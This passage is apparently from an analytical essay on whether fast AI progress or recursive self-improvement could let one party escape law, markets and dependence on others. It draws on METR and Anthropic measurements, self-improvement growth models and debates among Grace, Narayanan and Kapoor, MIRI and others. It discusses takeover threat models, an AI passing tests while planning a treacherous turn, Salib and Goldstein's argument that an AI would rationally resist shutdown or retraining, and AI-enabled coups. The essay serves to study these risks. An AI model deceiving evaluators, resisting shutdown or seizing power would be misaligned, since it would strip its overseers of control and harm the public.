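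The extra scores came from an unusual investigation in which Anthropic let METR see confidential data. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot see most of the reasons for METR's conclusion.

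AI companies can also get more out of the same model than their customers can. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that the companies run their AI with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. So even a public model may be able to do things for its owner that no customer has seen.

When gradual progress is kept secret, it can have some of the effects of a jump, because regulators and the public do not get the warning that weaker versions would have given them. Rival laboratories are less likely to be surprised, since they have unreleased models of their own and may be at nearly the same point.

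### Mathematics in autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

The release of 722 manuscripts certainly looked like a jump. But AI Impacts' formula gives no sensible size for it, because AI had solved almost no research problems until recently, so there was no long trend to compare it with. The release was small compared with mathematicians' total output. They publish something like a hundred thousand papers a year, so 722 would be less than 1% of the total. That comparison ignores how important each result is and how much it costs to produce, and a company that can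 get a result from a single prompt can easily ask for more.

Weaker versions had come first. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils, and in 2025 both it and OpenAI reached gold. Epoch AI's mathematics index was one of the three measures on which progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. Anyone following these results could have expected AI to start on research problems soon, though perhaps not hundreds at once.

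A proof is also a job that one mistake can ruin. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in October 2026. If a proof has a hundred steps, a model that gets 97% of steps right will complete about 5% of such proofs. At 98% it completes 13%, and at 99% it completes 37%. A small, steady gain in reliability would therefore be enough to take a model from a few results to many.

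OpenAI then released everything on one day. If it had run each new model on the same 4,000 problems and published the results every month, mathematicians might have seen ten solutions, then forty, then a hundred and fifty. Running the older models on these problems would show whether there was a real jump in capability or whether steady progress only looked sudden because of how it was released. Progress was steady if the previous model could solve 250 of the problems, but there was a real jump if it could solve only five.

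The earlier results suggest that progress was more likely steady, and that a threshold and a single release date made it look sudden. The difference would have mattered little to people outside the company who needed to prepare. OpenAI chose to publish its theorems, and anyone can now use them. If the model had been as good at breaking into computers and OpenAI had kept that secret, other people might have learned of the ability only when somebody used it on them.

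## Could AI that does AI research produce the jump?

A model that does AI research might make the next model better at AI research, whereas proving theorems does not by itself make the next model better at proving them. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why it might not. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can slow down even when machines do all the work.

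### A simple model of the feedback loop

Suppose AI does all of a company's AI research on a fixed number of chips. Software efficiency is the amount of research those chips can do. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers to look for the next improvement.

Whether this process speeds up depends on one number, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done so far). Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it. So

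time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the last, and with twice the workforce it takes only 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research, so twice the workforce needs twice as long. When r is exactly 1, the extra work and the extra workers cancel out. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go like this:

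| r | Each doubling takes | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | just over 3 years |
| 1 | the same time | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.83 | 1.15 times | 6, 6.9, 8, 9.2, 10.6 | just over 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 510 years |

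Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With r at 0.5, the company gets the first few doublings and then almost no further improvement. With r at 2, all the later doublings together take less than 21 months, however many there are, so the formula gives infinite efficiency within that time.

Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so r has to fall eventually. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs a model on its chips. If that code already uses half of what the chips can do, its efficiency can at most double. They also expect AI to be much better at some parts of AI research than at others, which could make progress come in spurts. It would speed up while AI worked through the easy gains in one area, then slow down once the remaining gains depended on something AI was bad at.

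### When would it look like a jump?

An intelligence explosion of this kind is fast continuous progress, but it could look like a jump to people who don't check often enough. If r is 2, a regulator who checks every six months would find the software twice as efficient as at the start on the first check, about six times as efficient on the second and 68 times on the third. Two months later, well before the fourth check, it would be about 1,800 times as efficient as at the start.

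AI Impacts' formula gives a surprisingly small jump even at the third check. The latest gain would have taken about fourteen months at the pace of the previous six months, so the jump is only about eight months. The company's own engineers would see no jump. A rival with a similar feedback loop might not see one either, though each month of the leader's lead would give it a larger advantage than before.

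The pace could also change abruptly when AI learns to do the last research tasks that only people could do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a limit on the speed of research while some tasks still need people. Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks and all the human researchers concentrate on the remaining tenth. If progress on one task can't make up for slow progress on another, research can go at most ten times as fast as it did without AI, even with unlimited computing power. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far tasks can make up for one another, the limit is about 370 times.

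Either way, the limit disappears once AI can do the last tenth. Outsiders might not know this had happened until they saw the results.

### What is r?

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Tadepalli's central estimate, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. That puts r at 1.07, barely above the threshold.

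Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates from Forethought (by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and by Davidson and Thomas Houlden) and from Epoch AI (by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill).

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range | Each doubling takes, at the central value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | several fields | none given | 1 to 4 | – |
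| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.89 times as long as the last |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.15 times |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.72 times |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.87 times |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.96 times |

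Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. Language models have the highest estimate and are presumably the best guide to future progress.

The biggest problem is that nobody knows how fast efficiency is growing. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year for leading models. If research effort triples every year, as they assume, those estimates put r between 0.83 and 2.1. Early evidence from automated research might not narrow that range quickly. In the table of doublings, the second doubling takes 5.3 months if r is 1.2 and 6.9 months if it is 0.83, and a noisy measurement could easily hide that difference.

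Tadepalli also objects to summing up the question in one number, because this assumes that enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. So Tadepalli adds a second condition for an explosion. The range of research tasks AI can do must grow fast enough, in addition to the old tasks becoming cheaper.

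Tadepalli tested the second condition using METR's time horizons. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon would let AI do about 60% of the work that still needed people. This gives a figure of 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to be above 1. The 3.45 figure may be too optimistic, because much research is harder to check than METR's tasks.

Tadepalli then ran a simulation 200,000 times, choosing the uncertain numbers at random each time, and 49% of the runs produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the runs, which is a firmer result. If that is right, the price of running an AI at a given level of ability is a better warning sign than how impressive the newest model is.

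### Is computing power for experiments a bottleneck?

AI research requires experiments as well as thinking, but the simple model includes only the thinking. Researchers have to train trial models to find out which ideas work, and this takes chips. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinkers would still need half the original time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other trial work, and only 10% for the final training of its models.

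In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their main model it does so easily, so an intelligence explosion is plausible even if the number of chips stays fixed. Their second model accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, and in that model extra thinking hardly helps unless computing power grows too. Whitfill and Wu say their data are limited.

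Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. This works only if a discovery can be tested on models much smaller than the ones it is meant to improve.

The history of AI gives some reason to think that efficiency gains depend on building bigger models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get bigger, and the remaining factor of about 2.6 was independent of size. If AI researchers on fixed chips could find only improvements that don't depend on size, Tadepalli's method would put r at about 0.1, and the feedback loop would fade almost at once.

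That is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have found methods suited to bigger computers because they kept getting bigger computers. With a fixed number of chips, they would have more reason to look for other kinds of improvement. AI systems doing research could also waste fewer experiments by choosing them better. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

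The world's AI computing capacity is also growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in money to buy more chips. This economic feedback loop could keep progress accelerating even if r is below 1. But it depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, so it would be slower than a software loop and much easier for other people to see.

The computing bottleneck is the strongest reason to doubt a sudden explosion inside one company. The 49% from Tadepalli's model doesn't account for the computing power needed for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

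### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the stronger claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that Bostrom and others have not provided it. He gives four further reasons for doubt: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical limits stop growth, and large increases in resources may bring only small increases in intelligence.

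He points to computer chips as evidence that ideas get harder to find. By one well-known estimate, doubling the density of a chip in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This doesn't show that r is below 1, because r already allows for ideas getting harder to find and its value depends on how much harder they get. Chip density doubled about twenty times over that period, while the number of researchers doubled only a little more than four times. That would make r roughly 5, although chipmakers also had far better equipment by the end.

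Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is better supported, since people still do some of the research and experiments still need chips. Physical limits rule out endless growth, but they matter less here because a company could get far ahead of everyone else without it. Software that became a thousand times as efficient before reaching a limit would have doubled in efficiency about ten times.

His last objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Epoch AI's capability index fits this quite well. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power or software efficiency adds about 15 points to the index, so exponential growth in efficiency produces only linear growth in the score.

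But 15 points can make a big difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that an even newer kind of model made them about four times as productive. They probably exaggerated, but few people would now doubt that the model helped.

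Thorstad's objections are most convincing against an explosion that lasts a long time, but a shorter one could still matter. Davidson and Houlden guessed in 2025 that a software explosion would probably (about 60%) produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, but had only about a 20% chance of producing more than ten years' worth. Even three years is much longer than the leads AI companies have over each other today.

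### How much AI research does AI do now?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own.

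*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured how much of its research work AI does. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's share of the work on a scale from no AI to full autonomy.

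The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but Anthropic's own models did the rating, and the company has not published the task list or the individual scores. The figure also depends on a threshold, so if Claude was already just below it in many categories, a small improvement could have moved a lot of them from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time. The figure also measures who does the work rather than how much faster the work goes.

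METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks had nearly doubled in speed, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. But the estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

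METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

AI could double the pace of research without starting an explosion. If r is below 1, the faster progress eventually fades unless people keep adding researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for the loop to already sustain itself, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index would have to make researchers about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

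Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a compound gain of only 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required AI to make them more than nine times as productive. The fourfold figure is itself probably too high, so the loop was most likely still some way below the threshold in spring 2026.

But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. The company presumably expected the AI programmers to be useful enough to justify the change, though it could be wrong about how much they help.

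Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. A faster way to train AI is easy to check, because researchers can test whether it reaches the same score with fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect acceleration to come first in such "narrow" skills, including mathematics and programming. In their model, AI can keep getting better at improving algorithms while its ability to do other useful work improves at an ordinary pace. They also note that a narrow system might discover a method of learning that quickly improves its other abilities.

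### Forecasts of an explosion

In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) 8%. These forecasts came before most of the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said more cautiously that such self-improvement had not happened yet and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

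Erdil is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. When Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu in April 2025, they first discussed why AGI would take another three decades.

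Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published two weeks before the debate, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

The comparison with mathematics is stronger for the parts of AI research that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, than for the parts that depend on large experiments. A model can try thousands of proofs and have a computer check each one using little computing power, but trying thousands of ways to train a leading model would take more chips than any company has. Patel may be right that AI will soon match the best researchers, but an explosion need not follow.

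Clark and Erdil may also disagree less than it seems from their numbers, because Clark was estimating the chance that AI could do the research, and Erdil was estimating the chance that this would set off an explosion. If Clark's 60% is right, and there is then a 50% chance that an explosion follows before 2029, the overall chance of an explosion by that date is 30%.

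## Would greater capability be enough to override law, markets and dependence on others?

An intelligence explosion would leave somebody with far better software than anyone else, but that software would not by itself give them power over money, weapons and people. Grace thinks intelligence brings much less power than people who write about AI tend to assume, and her argument starts from how humans gained their power.

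### Where human power comes from

People had brains much like ours for a couple of hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. They gained most of their power later, as each generation added to what earlier ones had learned. AI Impacts concludes that an AI only as clever as a person, working alone, would probably achieve about as much as Alice, the Stone Age genius: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

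Cleverness doesn't seem to bring much power within a modern society either. Someone twice as clever as everyone else can buy a bigger share of the technology available to everyone, but can't use technology that is twice as good. Grace cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and says that Mensa, a club for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world".

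Perhaps people are too alike for intelligence to make much difference between them. Grace doubts this, because the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while the gap between an amateur and someone making random moves is somewhere between 400 and 2,800. But nobody has been able to think a hundred times faster than other people or make copies of themselves, so we can't use comparisons between people to judge how much those advantages are worth.

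Even with John von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people. Grace infers that an AI somewhat cleverer than any person could save a lot of effort on one project, but could not replace human science as a whole. The usual reply is that people would run a huge number of copies of such an AI, and that copies which have read most of what people have published and share their results would be much more like a society than a single person.

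Grace accepts much of this. She guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing knowledge and working together, and thinks that what matters is how much thinking they do in total. All the AI systems in the world probably couldn't take over if they were together slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day civilisations.

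A hundred thousand people working for three years on the Manhattan Project did 300,000 years of work. 36,000 copies, each working a hundred times as fast as a person, could do that much in a month. But most of the project's people built and ran the factories that made uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, took only about 4% of the money. The copies could replace the designers straight away, but they would still depend on other people for the factories.

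An AI acting for itself would find it difficult to override law, markets and dependence on others, because it can't own a factory or sign a contract. Its owner collects the money for its work, and customers benefit from its discoveries. If employers can't tell what an AI will do, they may prefer a slightly worse human, or a human using simpler software. Humans also become more capable as their software improves. Grace points out that an AI artist would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had image generators.

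The argument about trust looks weaker than it did in 2022. Anthropic's staff now let Claude lead some of their research, though nobody has shown that such models are trustworthy. None of the legal disadvantages apply to a company or a state, which already has bank accounts, lawyers and land, and can hire people to build whatever its AI designs.

### Keeping capable AI from becoming powerful

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case without assuming that AI will be only slightly superhuman. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their Stone Age ancestors, but better tools and knowledge allow them to alter the planet's climate.

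Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable indefinitely. In their account, a catastrophe would take two further steps: capable systems gain a lot of power, and people then lose control of them. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly assume they can't prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining that power.

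They borrow their methods from older kinds of engineering. A company can give an AI only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install a circuit breaker that halts it when something looks wrong. They also expect organisations to test AI on small jobs before trusting it with big ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

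An AI planning a treacherous turn would pass all those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and say that developers can look inside a model and use other AI to catch it lying. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, disagree. MIRI's *The Problem* compares such tests to judging whether someone would abuse real power by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching.

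Markets and regulators can also keep a careless company in check. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and then lost its licence, which was a big part of why it fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Social media companies have faced much less pressure, partly because it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm.

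The example depends on Waymo, a safer company whose similar service let passengers and regulators do without Cruise. If one company's AI were far better than any other, customers who left would have to use something much worse, and a regulator who shut the company down would deprive the whole country of that AI. Even so, the company would need its customers for as long as it needed their money to pay for chips, electricity and staff.

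The essay leaves out two important cases, armies and dominant companies, which are among the parties most likely to escape the law. It excludes military AI on the grounds that the subject needs a separate analysis. It also concedes that a company might become so powerful that its failure would cause civilisation to collapse, and answers that governments should prevent such concentrations of power.

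### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to AI that improves itself. They say many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan later gave medicine as an example. AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

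This argument is convincing about companies that obey the law, but it can't show that a company would have to obey it. A firm waits for trial results because it can't legally sell the drug without them. That delay is itself one of the societal constraints whose survival is in question. Only physical delays, such as the days cells take to grow and the weeks concrete takes to harden, would also slow a company that ignored the law.

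Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct unless and until there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work. But his exception means that someone could accept everything he says about normal progress and still believe that a jump would free one party from constraint.

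In a note that September, Narayanan wrote that he expects people to keep the parts of a job that are too vague to hand over, even when AI can do every task that anyone can specify. Their involvement slows the work and gives them enough chances to see what the AI is doing. An AI that ran the entire process of improving itself would remove those chances. Narayanan considers that closed loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

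In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than AI's capabilities do. But they now take AI self-improvement seriously enough to measure it, and began by asking AI agents to do open-ended research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, rejects much of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor. They compare AGI, as some enthusiasts imagine it, to the alchemists' universal solvent, except that it dissolves human institutions.

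Some of the disagreement is only about speed. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each of the main claims about superintelligence combines a prediction about direction with one about speed. A reader can agree that AI will eventually do most research and still doubt that the world will change soon afterwards. Speed matters more than direction for the argument about escape, because institutions with thirty years to adapt may never face a party they can't handle.

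### How far above humans could AI get?

A party can't get far ahead at something people already do almost perfectly. The room for improvement above present human performance, called headroom, varies a lot between tasks. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. AI Impacts suggests that forks may already be 95% as good as they can be, in which case even a brilliant designer couldn't make one twice as useful. Weather forecasting has little headroom for a different reason. Small measurement errors soon grow large enough to make the forecast useless.

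Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, but doesn't think this is obvious. She describes a world with little headroom, where AI brings a short golden age of science, but only in fields where thinking was the main obstacle. In a contest, both sides may improve equally and neither gains an advantage, as when brilliant AI prosecutors face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers. But if one side has better lawyers, it wins a great many cases.

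Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at two skills that bear directly on power: forecasting events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how accurate any forecast can be, and that good human forecasters are already close to that limit.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that humans evolved on the African savannah, where nothing pushed them towards the best possible forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability has never depended on biology alone, since forecasters get better when polls improve or when they use AI themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI should be compared with people using good tools. But such tools protect people from a party that is far ahead only if they are nearly as good as that party's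 tools.

A small advantage can also be worth a lot if someone can use it often enough. Suppose an AI picks the better of two investments 55% of the time. It has about an 84% chance of being right more often than wrong over 101 choices, and a 99.9% chance over 1,001. An investor could get very rich that way, but a general planning a coup has only one attempt, and a 55% chance of success leaves a 45% chance of failure.

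There is little evidence that AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise tests that measure only whether people believe a claim, or whether they will give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Neither test shows that an AI could talk a guard into opening a vault. But a powerful party seldom needs this kind of persuasion, because it can pay people instead.

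MIRI expects far more room for AI to improve beyond human level. It points out that Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. Evolution couldn't easily make human brains larger, partly because of the width of the birth canal, whereas a company can use ten times as many chips. *The Power of Intelligence*, a forum post on the limits of superintelligence, likewise calls it suspicious to assume that humans are near the limit. But it adds that even a mind with unlimited memory and computing power would have to obey the laws of physics.

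MIRI imagines a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed and do about two hundred years' thinking every week. It concludes that they would beat humanity for the same reason a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

MIRI concedes that such fast thinkers would still have to wait for physical tests. Suppose a new technology takes people eight years of thinking and two years of physical tests. At ten thousand times the speed, the thinking takes seven hours, but the project still takes two years. MIRI answers that fast thinkers would plan so carefully that they would need few tests, as the designers of space probes do. If planning removed nine-tenths of the testing, the project would take about ten weeks.

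Ten weeks is well within the leads that AI companies have today, while two years gives everyone else time to notice. Space probes are also a favourable example, because engineers know the laws of motion very well. Nobody understands a human body or a foreign army that well, so careful thought can replace far fewer tests there. A large lead in capability would probably bring power over software and finance first, and over physical things more slowly.

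### A game between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein ask whether the law could keep the peace if an AI became about as powerful as the most dangerous groups of people. They argue that present law would make matters worse.

An AI is its owner's property, and the owner may switch it off or retrain it at will. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, the owner would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI that can reason about other people's plans will expect this, and it has reason to resist because being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goals. The authorities then have reason to use more force, which gives the AI more reason to resist.

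Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other. The following payoffs are invented, but they have the structure of the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein describe. The first number in each pair is for the humans.

| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
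|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AIs hold back, the humans get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AIs attack, the humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The humans do better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for the AIs. So both sides attack and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

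Humans and AIs can't prevent conflict by signing a peace treaty, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help much either, since they already expect their owners to switch them off.

Some people have proposed giving AIs a right not to be switched off, mainly because AIs might be able to suffer. Salib and Goldstein doubt that people could credibly promise to keep respecting this right as AI improved. The right would also help AIs at people's expense. In the table, each side needs more than 5 from peace before it stops wanting to attack, but peace is worth only 6 in total, so no division gives both sides enough.

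Trade can benefit both sides. If AIs could make contracts, for example, people might offer them computing time in return for a cure for some cancer. AIs would also need the right to own property, because nobody works for pay that others can take, and the right to sue people who harm them. Corporations already have all of these rights, though they aren't human.

Suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 8 for each side. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5, so neither side wants to attack first. But a side that expects an attack does better to fight, and the war remains possible. If each side thinks there is a chance p that the other will keep the peace, then

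value of peace = 8p

value of attacking = 5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1

Peace is the better choice when p is more than 1/4. If trade raised the value of peace only to 6, p would have to be more than 1/2. The more the two sides gain by trading, the less they need to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of small deals over many years to be worth far more than a single victory.

This conflicts with Grace's account, in which AIs are safer partly because they have no rights and earn no wages. Both accounts could be right about different AIs. An AI that people can reliably switch off is probably safer without its own money, while an AI that might win a fight against people may be safer if it has something to lose. It would be hard to know when to change the rules, and AI companies would resist a law that let the models they had paid for keep their earnings.

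### When one side is far stronger

Salib and Goldstein limit their result to AIs of moderate power, a very wide range around human level. They think people can always control weaker systems, including GPT-4. An AI above that range might be able to overpower humanity reliably and need nothing from it.

If the AI in the table were certain to win with almost no losses, it would get about 5 by attacking, whatever the humans did, so its choice would no longer depend on trust. It would keep the peace only if trading with people were worth more to it than everything it could take from them.

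Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to offer for a long time, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing time to do $10,000 worth of research or $100 worth of bookkeeping, and a person takes a week to do the same bookkeeping. The AI still gains by paying the person $90, because doing the books itself would cost it $10,000 in lost research. The person therefore has work despite being worse than the AI at everything, but $90 a week may not be enough to live on.

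MIRI further objects that comparative advantage shows only that trading with someone is better than ignoring him, not that it is better than taking what he has. After people invented the car, they stopped relying on horses and turned many of the surplus ones into glue. If the land and electricity that keep our bookkeeper alive could instead run machines earning $1,000 a week, an AI that cared only about output would rather take those resources than trade.

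MIRI is right about this. The argument for trade works only while an attack is risky or takes a lot of resources, so contracts can't by themselves restrain a party that is far stronger than everyone else. Hart reached much the same conclusion about law among unequal people. Rivals that could punish an attack would make it riskier, but the protection would then come from those rivals, and the contracts would depend on them.

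A capability jump is a particular problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal. If AI improves gradually, it might spend years at moderate power, during which people and AIs could build a history of profitable trade. After a large enough jump, an AI that was previously too weak to need rights might be so strong that rights no longer matter to it.

### A ruler who needs fewer people

An AI can be dangerous even without goals of its own. Salib and Goldstein note that if two groups of people each aligned an AI perfectly with their own narrow interests, the AIs would be in conflict. Human rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and this dependence has often stopped them.

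On the night of 3 December 2024, for example, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Members got in anyway and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, which was over by morning. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it attributed the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who were slow to carry out their orders.

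Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection. Once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer has to convince people to do it (Davidson discusses the paper in a podcast interview, Filan (2025), *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*).

As a hypothetical example, suppose an illegal order succeeds only if fifty officers all obey, and each has a 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all fifty obey is about 8%. If AI that never refuses does the work of forty-five of them, the chance rises to about 77%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and a few refusals may lead to many more. Replacing officers with AI would also make refusals less likely to spread.

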